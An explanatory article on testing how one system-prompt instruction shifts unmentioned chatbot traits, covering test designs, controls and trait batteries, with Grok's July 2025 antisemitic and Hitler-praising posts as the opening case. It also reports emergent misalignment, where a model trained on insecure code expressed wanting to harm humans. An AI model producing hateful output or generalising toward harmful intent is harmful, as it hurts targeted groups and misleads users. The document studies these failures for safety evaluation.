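# Measuring unintended trait changes caused by one system-prompt instruction

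## What an off-target trait shift is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through training and partly through a system prompt, which is text they place before the conversation. Editing a system prompt is quick and needs no retraining, so developers do it often. But adding or removing a single instruction can also change behaviour that the instruction does not mention. This side effect is an off-target trait shift. A widely publicised suspected case occurred on the social network X in July 2025.

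### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and people on X use it by typing "@grok" in a post. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a software update added a set of old instructions to Grok's existing ones. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A fuller copy of the statement, on a web page titled *Groks instructies*, gives the shutdown time as 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

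In between, Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism". A user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem. Grok named Adolf Hitler, and in a later reply described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) collected these posts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

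xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause. An ablation removes one component, here one line of the prompt, to see what that component was causing. The company blamed three lines, which Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced on his weblog:

- an instruction to "tell it like it is", without fear of offending the politically correct;
- an instruction to take in the "tone, context and language" of a post and mirror them in the reply;
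- an instruction to answer "just like a human", to be engaging, and not to repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these three lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence.

That may well be what happened, but xAI published no ablation data. The update added eleven lines at once, and xAI's statement does not report how many posts were tested, how often hateful replies appeared with and without each line, or whether one of the three blamed lines was enough or all three were needed. The exact wording is also slightly uncertain. In the full copy, the first line appears once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is", and the second line reappears as an instruction to "follow the tone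 and context". Willison noted that the blamed sentence does not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI had published, so outsiders could not look it up there.

Another prompt change could also have caused the antisemitic posts. Around the same weekend, xAI had edited Grok's public system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about that edit on the morning of 8 July, and Willison's first guess, two days later, was that these public lines had caused the posts. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Because the two prompt changes went live within days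 of each other and xAI withdrew both in the same week, timing alone cannot show which one was responsible. xAI's next published prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims, this time if "empirical evidence" backed them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Presumably xAI had decided that this line did not cause the posts, but outsiders have no independent evidence for that.

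Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame Grok's behaviour on a system prompt update, because prompt tweaks do not push other companies' models into Nazism. He added that if the update did unlock the behaviour, xAI's approach to model safety was looser than its competitors'. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had manipulated Grok into its posts "easily falsified". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, some of the antisemitic replies appeared in threads without clear context or prompting. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* suggested that Grok's training data might have grown more hateful over time, but the article notes that a slow drift would not explain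 a change after one update.

Bicking's objection and xAI's account can both be true. The lines could have triggered the behavior, and the model's training could be the reason they did. The effect would then depend on both the lines and the model, and the same eleven lines might do little in another chatbot or a later Grok. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a small illustration. It put questions about Nazism to several systems, in some conversations as a user who said that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly". Grok gave that user the strongest condemnation of Nazism on the scale at every turn, as did GPT, Claude and Gemma. A sympathetic user was evidently not enough to make that version of Grok agree. xAI would have had to publish a comparison showing whether such a user would have been enough in July 2025 without the added lines.

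### The terms, and a worked example

A *system prompt* is the text the developer places before the conversation to set how the model behaves. A *line* is one instruction in it, and the unit that a tester adds or removes. The *baseline prompt* is the system prompt without the edit under test. (If the edit is a deletion, the baseline still contains the line.)

A *trait* is a behavioural tendency that a tester can score across many questions, such as honesty or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A single reply, however bad, is not enough to show a trait. The *target trait* is the one the developer wants the instruction to change, and an *off-target shift* is a change in any other trait. Some papers call this spillover.

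For a line $\ell$ added to a baseline prompt $P$, the shift in a trait $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\,s_t(P+\ell,\,q) - s_t(P,\,q)\,\right]$$

where $s_t(P,q)$ is the average score on trait $t$ of the model's replies to question $q$ under prompt $P$, and the expectation runs over the questions in the test. The same formula serves for the target trait and for all the others.

Suppose the developer of a chatbot that advises small businesses finds it mealy-mouthed and adds the line "Be blunt and do not soften criticism" to its system prompt. A user describes a plan for a café whose rent is higher than its likely takings. Under the baseline prompt, the chatbot praises the idea and doesn't mention the rent until the fourth paragraph. With the line added, it says in the first sentence that the café will lose money. The edit has made the chatbot more direct, as the developer intended.

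The instruction may also change traits other than directness. The chatbot might become more hostile and call the user a fool for considering the lease. It might become more or less sycophantic, giving way more or less readily than before when the user insists that the numbers are fine. It might also stop refusing when another user asks for help reading a partner's private messages. The instruction doesn't mention insults, flattery or spying, and a developer who tests only for directness will not find out whether it affects them.

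Suppose an instruction meant to increase directness changes a model's scores as follows, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100: directness rises from 40 to 70, hostility rises from 3 to 9, sycophancy falls from 35 to 22, and compliance with harmful requests stays at 2. The off-target shifts are +6 in hostility and −13 in sycophancy. Most developers would welcome the drop in sycophancy, but it is still off-target because nobody intended it. A larger shift is not necessarily more important. If harmful compliance rose from 2 to 4, that shift would be smaller than the other two but probably the only one that would justify delaying a release.

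The developer has to name the target trait before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can too easily decide afterwards that "blunt" was meant to include some hostility.

### Lines that fail, and lines that work too well

A new instruction can cause two other problems, and a tester who mistakes either one for an off-target shift will choose the wrong fix.

The instruction may have no effect on its target trait. Language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", as Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR. In the café example, directness would then stay at 40. But the request for bluntness could still raise hostility, and a tester who checked only directness would conclude that the instruction was harmless.

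The model may also follow the instruction too literally and show the requested behaviour where the developer would not have wanted it. For example, the blunt chatbot might give a one-line answer to a user who is closing the shop because her husband has died. In May 2025, two months before the Hitler posts, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball pitcher's pay, as Czopek recounts. If xAI's description of the edit is right, the subject came from the instruction, and the fault was that Grok raised it in unrelated conversations.

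Tone is a harder case. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations on X, includes a user who swears at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet are moving in boiling water. Grok swears back and explains that heat is acting on the muscle proteins. This reply would simply be following instructions if Grok had been told to reflect the tone of a post, since the register changed but the explanation is still factual. If Grok had also started to agree with whatever the angry user believed, a second trait would have changed.

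One way to sort such cases is to show the line to someone who has not seen the replies and ask what it should produce in a given situation. Replies that match the prediction count as literal following. By this standard, the July incident looks mixed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek it was like turning a dial, where asking for political incorrectness produces "a flood of politically incorrect posts." That explanation treats the replies as literal following, and a hateful reply in an already hateful thread also fits the line about reflecting tone and context. But a reader of the eleven lines would be unlikely to predict praise for Hitler in a thread with nothing hateful to reflect. These unprompted replies are therefore the best evidence that something off-target had changed, though the reports of them give no count.

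The two problems need different fixes. When a model follows an instruction too literally, the developer can narrow the wording, for instance by asking Grok to match a post's language but not its opinions. If a trait the instruction never mentioned has shifted, there may be no specific wording to correct, so the developer has to try other phrasings and score each one, or remove the instruction.

### Why unmentioned traits would move at all

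Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offer one explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text. To predict what people in that text will say next, the model has to represent what sort of people they are, so it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". The researchers argue that this second phase mostly refines one of these characters, and that the behaviour users see is largely that character's.

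If this is right, an instruction switches on one behaviour and also gives the model evidence about who is speaking. Blunt people in novels, interviews and web forums tend to share other traits (some are rude, few are flatterers), so a model that predicts a blunt speaker's words will tend to predict words that reflect those traits too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this more exact. Marks and colleagues give no such formula for prompts, so what follows is only a sketch of the idea. Let $t(c)$ be how strongly a character $c$ shows some trait, and let $w(c)$ be how probable the new line would be if $c$ were the one speaking. Adding the line reweights every character by $w(c)$, and the average level of the trait then moves by

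$$\Delta_t = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,t)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average both run over the characters that were plausible under the baseline prompt. A trait moves if it goes together with the line across those characters and stays put if it does not. When training has left only one plausible character, there is nothing to reweight and no shift. That would be one way to read Bicking's remark that other companies' models do not budge.

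Most of Marks and colleagues' evidence concerns training. The most striking example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express a desire to harm humans. Their explanation is that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably not a nice person, and the model generalised to behaving like such a person. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, nearly the same data no longer made the model broadly misaligned, because writing bad code on request is weak evidence about a person's character.

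The evidence for system prompts is thinner. Marks and colleagues cite work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. That work found that system prompts and training data shift a model along the same directions. They also cite a finding that some conversations, such as emotional ones, can make a model drift from its usual Assistant character with no change to its training. Both findings suggest that context can select a character, but neither shows how far one added line will move a given trait, so experiments have to measure that.

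Proponents of this account are unsure how complete it is. Second-phase training does seem to create some new mechanisms, which they note often have to do with things like refusal. A system-prompt line could conceivably act on those mechanisms directly and make a chatbot refuse less without making it resemble a different sort of person. If the line has only weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests may change by itself, whereas a change in character should also change hostility and other traits that go with such compliance in people.

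A tester can measure a trait shift without first knowing the mechanism behind it. The shift is the difference between two sets of scores, one with the instruction and one without, and it is the same whether it came from a change of character, a weakened refusal mechanism, or something nobody has thought of. The persona account helps the tester choose what to test, since it makes hostility an obvious trait to check after a request for bluntness. If the account is wrong, the tester will have picked some unhelpful questions, but the scores on those questions will still be correct.

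## Adding and removing one line

The same line can shift a trait by very different amounts depending on the rest of the prompt. A developer could add "Be blunt and do not soften criticism" to an almost empty prompt, delete it from a prompt with twenty other instructions, or try it with and without another line that looks risky. The tester therefore has to choose the comparison that matches the developer's decision.

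### The three designs

An add-one test suits a developer who is deciding whether to introduce a line. The tester:

1. names the target trait and picks a fixed set of questions;
2. collects several replies to each question under the baseline prompt;
3. adds the line, changes nothing else, and collects the same number of replies;
4. scores all the replies without knowing which prompt produced them, and subtracts question by question.

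If there are several candidate lines, each goes into its own copy of the baseline. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They wrote a system prompt for each of 24 traits and scored the model under each prompt on all 24 traits. With at least 100 test questions per trait, 24 prompts and a baseline require at least 60,000 replies per model at one reply per question. They measured each shift from the unmodified model, so their numbers may not carry over to a line that sits among dozens of others.

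A remove-one test starts from the full prompt, deletes one line, scores the replies, and restores the line before deleting the next. This suits a developer who already has a problem and wants to know which deletion would fix it. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) ran such a test on the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the prompt's 56 blocks, 22 could be removed without breaking the agent's tools or its security policy. Mason deleted these one at a time and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions. With the English prompt, every deletion reduced overall adherence. Deleting the block about time estimates, for example, lowered average adherence by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1, but deleting the same block from a Spanish translation of the prompt raised it by 0.078. Mason measured adherence rather than character, used only three trials per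 question, and relied on machine translation. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat a line's effect as fixed.

Deleting a line that matters can also leave the output unchanged. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an arithmetic prompt with three removable parts, one of which is an instruction to report a smaller number than the model calculated. Deleting that instruction left all five sampled answers at 1. But when the researchers instead deleted a part about converting units, four answers became 60 and one became 30, because the model had followed the "smaller number" instruction in that sample. One answer in five is weak evidence, but the same could happen with traits. A line that encourages hostility might appear to have no effect as long as another line keeps the replies polite.

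In a factorial design, the tester runs every combination of the chosen lines. Two lines need four prompts (neither line, A only, B only, and both), and each further line doubles the number. The table shows how many prompts are needed for three lines and for eleven, which is how many xAI's update added to Grok's prompt.

| Design | What the tester learns | Prompts for 3 lines | Prompts for 11 lines |
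|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | What each line does to the current prompt | 4 | 12 |
| Remove-one | What each deletion does to the full prompt | 4 | 12 |
| Baseline, each line alone, and each pair | Which pairs interact in the baseline | 7 | 67 |
| Full factorial | Every interaction, including those among three or more lines | 8 | 2,048 |

With 200 questions and five replies to each, testing one prompt requires 1,000 replies. Most developers can test twelve prompts, which takes 12,000 replies, but not 2,048, which takes about two million.

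Researchers often run only some of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component can be separated from the effect of a pair. However, a half-size design of this kind mixes the effects of pairs with each other. With components A, B, C and D, a rise in hostility caused by A and B together would look the same in the data as one caused by C and D together. The researchers also had to add the combination they expected to work best, since it was not among the eight. A tester who runs only some of the combinations should likewise include the exact prompt that the developer intends to release.

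In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 24 conditions instead of 120 by choosing three pairs of factors to examine in advance. Mason used a covering array, a set of prompts in which every pair of blocks is absent together at least once. This makes it possible to look for suspicious pairs with few prompts, but each suspicious pair still needs its own four-prompt test because the other blocks also differ from prompt to prompt.

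For a long prompt, a sensible order is to run add-one and remove-one tests on all the lines, then a full factorial on the three or four that look worst. For eleven lines, the first step takes 24 prompts, because each of the two tests needs eleven variants and its own starting prompt.

### Why there may be no single line to blame

Suppose that a chatbot's average hostility, on a scale from 0 to 100, comes out as follows under four prompts. The numbers are invented.

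| | Without line B | With line B |
|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 10 | 13 |
| With line A | 12 | 30 |

Adding line A alone raises hostility by 2, and adding line B alone raises it by 3. If the effects simply added up, both lines together would give 15. They actually give 30, and the missing 15 points are the interaction:

$$I_{AB} = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0 = 30 - 12 - 13 + 10 = 15$$

Here $s_0$ is the score with neither line. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) uses the same formula to test whether two components of a recommendation system contribute more together than separately.

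A tester who ran only add-one tests would approve both lines. With only remove-one tests, the tester would find that deleting A lowers hostility by 17 points and deleting B lowers it by 18, and might conclude that each line causes a serious problem. Both sets of measurements are correct, but it would be a mistake to read the 18 points as line B's share of the increase, because the two drops add up to 35 and hostility rose by only 20. The release history can mislead in the same way. If A went live in March and B in April, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 18 points to B, while the opposite order would attribute 17 to A.

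Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 9.5 and B a share of 10.5. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. The shares add up to 20 only because the rule splits the interaction equally, and they don't help the developer decide what to delete. The remove-one figures are more useful for that decision because they show that deleting either line removes most of the hostility, so the developer can keep whichever line is more useful.

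The opposite pattern is easier to miss. Suppose the hostility scores are 10 with neither line, 28 with A, 29 with B and 30 with both. Each line is enough to cause the problem by itself, but deleting only A lowers the score by 1 and deleting only B lowers it by 2, so both lines look harmless when removed one at a time. The interaction is −17. xAI's claim that three lines caused Grok's posts fits either pattern, and the company would need to test all eight combinations of those lines, with the rest of the update in place, to tell which pattern occurred.

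An interaction also depends on whether effects are compared as differences or as ratios. With scores of 10, 20, 20 and 40, the formula gives an interaction of 10, yet each line doubles the hostility whether or not the other is present. In the main example, there is an interaction either way, since a 1.2-fold and a 1.3-fold increase would together give 15.6, well below 30. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple shift takes about twice as many replies per prompt, because it combines four averages instead of two.

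### Controls for the added line

If hostility rises after the developer adds the bluntness line, the cause could be the line's meaning, its wording, its place in the prompt, or simply the presence of one more instruction. A tester can distinguish these possible causes by running extra prompts.

| Control | Example | What it means if hostility rises just as much |
|---|---|---|
| Sham line | "Put the month before the day in dates." | The content of the bluntness line is probably not the cause |
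| Paraphrase | "Give criticism plainly, without cushioning it." | The rise does not depend on one choice of words |
| Same line, moved | The original line at the top of the prompt instead of the bottom | The rise does not depend on where the line sits |
| Behaviour without a character | "State the most serious problem in the first sentence." | The rise comes with direct criticism itself, whoever seems to be speaking |

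Sham lines are necessary because even meaningless text can change what a model does. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. The models usually tried to do both, and followed only the second instruction 3.8% of the time on average. Adding a few words of lorem ipsum (placeholder Latin) before the second instruction raised the figure to 26.3%, and phrases that invoked authority raised it to 55.1%. Without the lorem ipsum control, readers would have attributed the whole 51-point increase to authority, although only about 29 points of it exceeded the effect of filler.

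This setup probably exaggerates the problem, since a model given two conflicting requests in one message is easily swayed toward either. Lorem ipsum is also conspicuous, and the Qwen models sometimes turned it into a heading. An ordinary but irrelevant instruction makes a better sham for a system prompt. Several are better than one, because any single sham might affect a trait by accident, and the spread across them shows how much the scores move when nothing relevant has changed. Putting the sham and the real line in the same position also helps, because every later instruction then stays in the same place.

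A prompt's length can also affect the results. Mason's Mandarin translation was less than half as long as the English prompt, so he padded it with neutral filler to the same length. Gemini Flash 2.0's score on an instruction to communicate in text then rose from 0 to 1, while Claude Haiku 4.5's score on an instruction to delegate complex analysis fell from 1.0 to 0.28. For the same reason, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text control of matching length for studies of models' internal representations.

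İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, proposes a rule that also works well for trait tests. An added text has to do better than the prompt without it, and then better than a placebo with the same form. İşcan applied the rule to small coding models that were retrying programs they had failed to write. Out of 40 hard cases, the models passed the public tests in 10 when the prompt described their earlier errors and in 12 with a placebo that left out the error content, so under the rule no benefit can be credited to the error descriptions. İşcan adds that this does not prove the two texts equivalent. Likewise, if a bluntness line does no better than its placebo, a tester should not conclude that the two have the same effect.

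The control that asks for a behaviour without implying a character helps test the persona account, in which a line shifts unmentioned traits by making some kinds of speaker more likely. The tester has to compare versions that change the target trait by about the same amount. If "Be blunt" then raises hostility and "State the most serious problem in the first sentence" does not, the implied speaker is a plausible cause. If the plainer instruction raised directness by only 10 points and "Be blunt" raised it by 30, a smaller rise in hostility would be expected even if the implied speaker had no effect.

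Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They change one stated attribute of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, and ask the model under the same prompt about both a risky decision and an unrelated choice of colour. A method for keeping the colour choice stable passes only if the model's response to the risk description keeps at least 90% of its original strength. Without this requirement, a model that ignored the description altogether would get a perfect score.

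### How much wording and order matter

The measured effect of rewording a prompt varies between experiments. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) asked a model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then repeated this with three rewordings of the system prompt that kept every rule and threshold. The new labels matched the old ones 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. Mason found a much larger effect in one case. When he rewrote a block about code commits as a flat list of what was required and what was disabled, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that block in the Mandarin prompt rose from 0 to 1.

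By contrast, *KairosAgent* (2026) rephrased a tool-use policy in a system prompt, and accuracy changed by at most 1.95 percentage points, with no consistent direction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 questions with paraphrases and found no reliable change in the behaviour of four models. Its procedure is worth copying. One model wrote the paraphrases, and two others separately checked that each kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally, and differed in wording.

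An edit can also make an instruction less explicit without changing the task. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu tested prompts that required a three-part answer. When the prompt implied this format instead of stating it, the number of replies that broke it rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48. I would not count this as a pure paraphrase, but developers routinely make such edits and think of them as tidying up.

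The order and placement of instructions also affect results. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gave models scheduling problems and reports that shuffling the constraints changed the results more clearly than paraphrasing them did. Most of the paraphrase effects were close to run-to-run noise. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and did not detectably change for Claude Sonnet 5. In a test of sycophancy, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) moved an instruction from the second turn to the first. One small model's score rose by 14.3 points (p = 0.085) and another's fell by 7.8 (p = 0.017), though the larger shift could be chance.

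An instruction's position within a single list or file seems to have a less predictable effect. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models follow earlier constraints more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models do better with later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent pattern across models. McMillan placed one instruction at five points in a 250-line configuration file, and compliance stayed between 61.8% and 67.7%, a range that chance could explain, though his experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 6 points. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did.

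Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy or obedience, so a developer can't use them to predict how much a paraphrase will change hostility. They do show that the effect of paraphrasing depends on the model. Testing three to five paraphrases and two positions on the model the developer will release is more informative than any published average. If hostility rises under only one wording, the developer can use another.

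### What to keep the same

Both prompts need the same model version, sampling settings, tools and scoring method, and the tester should record all of them. McMillan saved the exact model name and a digital fingerprint of every configuration file, and fixed the version of Claude Code. But Claude Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code than the other models, and that version turned on a different thinking mode by default. Opus 4.7 followed the instruction 82.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 54.9%, but McMillan could not tell how much of the gap came from the model. The provider of an online model may also update it during a test. Alternating between the two prompts, instead of finishing one before starting the other, spreads the effect of an update over both.

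The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and the maximum reply length. Hunter and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) throughout. The same length limit can affect two prompts differently. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the limit cut off almost nine in ten of one small model's answers when the prompt didn't tell it to be brief. A bluntness line that shortens replies could create the same imbalance, with the limit cutting off the baseline's closing paragraphs, where a chatbot often puts its caveats.

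The available tools must also stay the same. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* compared an improved set of instructions with simpler ones, and switched off an extra class of tools that came with the improved set so that the tools could not explain the gain. The judge's instructions must not change either. When Zhu rescored eight saved replies with a revised judge prompt, the number counted as broken went from eight to zero.

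### Long conversations and hostile posts

Most of the tests so far measure one reply to one question. That can overstate an effect that fades, or miss one that takes time to appear. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text. McMillan also found a decline within coding sessions, where the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. He noticed this only after looking at the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline.

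Models can also drift without any edit to the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran conversations of up to 15 turns between models and simulated users, with no system prompt. The models' activations moved furthest from the usual Assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it in coding and writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found drift in long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A tester therefore has to run long conversations under both prompts and subtract one prompt's score from the other's at the same turn, such as the first, fifth and fifteenth. A tester who only compared turn fifteen with turn one under the new prompt would attribute to the new line drift that happens anyway.

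The tester can paste the same earlier turns into the conversations with and without the line, which isolates the line's effect on the next reply. Alternatively, a simulated user can respond freely. This is noisier but closer to real use, and it is the only way to see whether a shift reinforces itself. For example, one rude reply may anger the user, which may then lead to a ruder reply.

An instruction to mirror a post's tone poses a similar problem, because it does little unless the post is hostile. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated social media users from samples of their tweets, and the larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the samples. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found, from reading individual outputs, that models tend to repeat profanity in their input and sometimes escalate it. Neither experiment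 added or removed a system-prompt line, so the tester has to find out whether a given line makes replies more toxic.

The four-prompt design also works here, with the post taking the place of line B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mirroring line raises hostility from 3 to 4 when the post is neutral and from 8 to 35 when the post is hostile. The interaction is 35 − 8 − 4 + 3 = 26, but a tester who used only neutral posts would measure a shift of 1.

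## Building a set of trait tests

Comparing two prompts can reveal shifts only in the traits the tester scores, so the tester needs a trait battery, a fixed set of questions and scoring rules covering many traits.

### Choosing the traits

The obvious traits to test are those the new instruction might imply. For an instruction to be blunt, these include impatience, overconfidence, hostility and sycophancy. Research on human personality suggests others, although Hunter and colleagues found that it only modestly predicts which traits shift together when models are trained.

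The set should also include traits that would do serious harm if they changed, even if no one expects the instruction to change them. For most chatbots, these include dishonesty and compliance with harmful requests.

The battery also needs a few traits that the line isn't expected to affect. The 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues tested include caring about aesthetics and strict adherence to procedures, and there is no obvious reason for bluntness to affect either. If they shift as much as hostility does, either the line has changed the model more broadly than expected or something is wrong with the scoring. The rest of the list is a good starting point for a general chatbot and includes spitefulness, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy, cooperation, caring about the user, and claiming to be sentient. The list has no hostility trait, so the café developer would have to write one.

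Chatbots for patients, pupils or office tasks need traits specific to that work. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compiled an inventory of 53 traits: 17 for clinicians, 8 for elementary-school teaching, 9 for agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and 19 general ones. Each trait comes with a description of its high and low ends and 40 questions. These six seem worth testing after a bluntness edit:

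| Product | Trait | High end | Situation in a sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Premature reassurance | Soothes the user before finding out what is wrong | A user can't leave the house for fear that people will judge them |
| Clinical | Rupture recognition | Notices when a user feels mistrustful or misunderstood, and tries to repair it | A user says that opening up always backfires |
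| Teaching | Patient | Explains again without irritation | A child isn't sure whether 30 is bigger than 13 |
| Teaching | Gentle | Corrects mistakes with encouragement | A child gets stuck halfway through sounding out a word |
| Agent | Autonomous | Takes the next step without waiting for instructions | A user wants a polished follow-up to yesterday's call |
| Agent | Ethical | Keeps to legal and moral limits even when that is less efficient | Another agent suggests leaving a side effect out of a customer FAQ |

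The developer should decide in advance which direction of change would be bad for each trait. A psychologist working with Zeng and colleagues labelled seven clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable, but considered one of the seven, an exploratory stance, desirable only in moderation. Another clinician might well disagree, and a stance that suits weekly therapy could be wrong for a crisis line.

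The inventory's eight teaching traits are all desirable and concern the tutor's manner, so a developer would have to add a test for whether the tutor does the child's homework. The children's questions are hypothetical, and a developer who has real ones should use them.

Borrowed definitions can also overlap with the target trait. The inventory's definition of "impolite" begins with bluntness. If the café developer scored replies against that definition, the line's intended effect would show up as an off-target shift.

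### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

The easiest way to measure a trait is to give the chatbot a personality questionnaire. The tester asks it to rate its agreement with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion" and adds up the ratings. Alternatively, the tester can ask for ordinary free-form answers and have a judge, a language model with a written rubric, score them. This takes more work and introduces the judge's errors, but it measures behaviour. Recent evidence suggests that models' descriptions of themselves often don't match how they behave.

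In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Each scenario has two actions to choose from, one of which shows the trait being tested. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept only the 2,262 that all three approved. They then collected 20 free-form answers per scenario from each of 25 models and used a judge to match each answer to one of the two actions.

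All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in scenarios where people were divided about what to do, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-reports also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive.

That comparison is between models, but a developer testing a prompt needs to know whether one model's questionnaire score and behaviour change together. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They ran 11 models under many combinations of temperature, random seed and system-prompt wording, and correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour on four tasks. One questionnaire measured the Big Five, the standard broad traits of personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).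 The other asked about the specific behaviour in the task, such as how the model intended to play a card game.

The Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing. On the tasks for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the best correlations were 0.06 to 0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. The specific questions did much better as long as they were in the same conversation as the task:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
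|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result suggests that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because the relationship disappeared when the model's answers were no longer in the conversation. The implicit bias result is worse for a tester, since models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found that models' stable self-reported traits do not consistently predict what they do.

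Kocielnik and colleagues also prompted the models with descriptions of 30 characters. This made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make the models' behaviour match them. A system-prompt line could have the same effect. A chatbot given the instruction "Be blunt" will probably report that it is blunt, even if its reply to the café owner is not.

A questionnaire may still work for some models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept average correlations of about 0.65 between separate conversations. But a tester would need to run behavioural tests to find out whether another model does the same, and the questionnaire would then add little.

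Taubenfeld and colleagues' format is a good compromise for traits that show up in decisions. Matching an answer to one of two actions is easier than grading it, and the judge agreed with the researchers' labels on all 100 answers they checked. However, the researchers told the models to commit to one action, so this format cannot detect whether an instruction makes a chatbot hedge more. It also doesn't measure degrees of a trait, so traits such as hostility need a graded scale.

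### How Hunter and colleagues built their battery

For each of the 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues prepared seed scenarios for generating questions, a pair of system prompts that bring out high and low levels of the trait, and a rubric for scoring replies from 0 to 100. Every question has two reference answers, one high on the trait and one low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally wrote most of these answers. Each trait has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, with 3,683 test questions in total.

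The split between training and test questions is useful for prompt edits too. A developer who rewords a line until the scores look good may have fitted the wording to those particular questions. To avoid this, the developer can use the training questions while editing and save the test questions for the final comparison.

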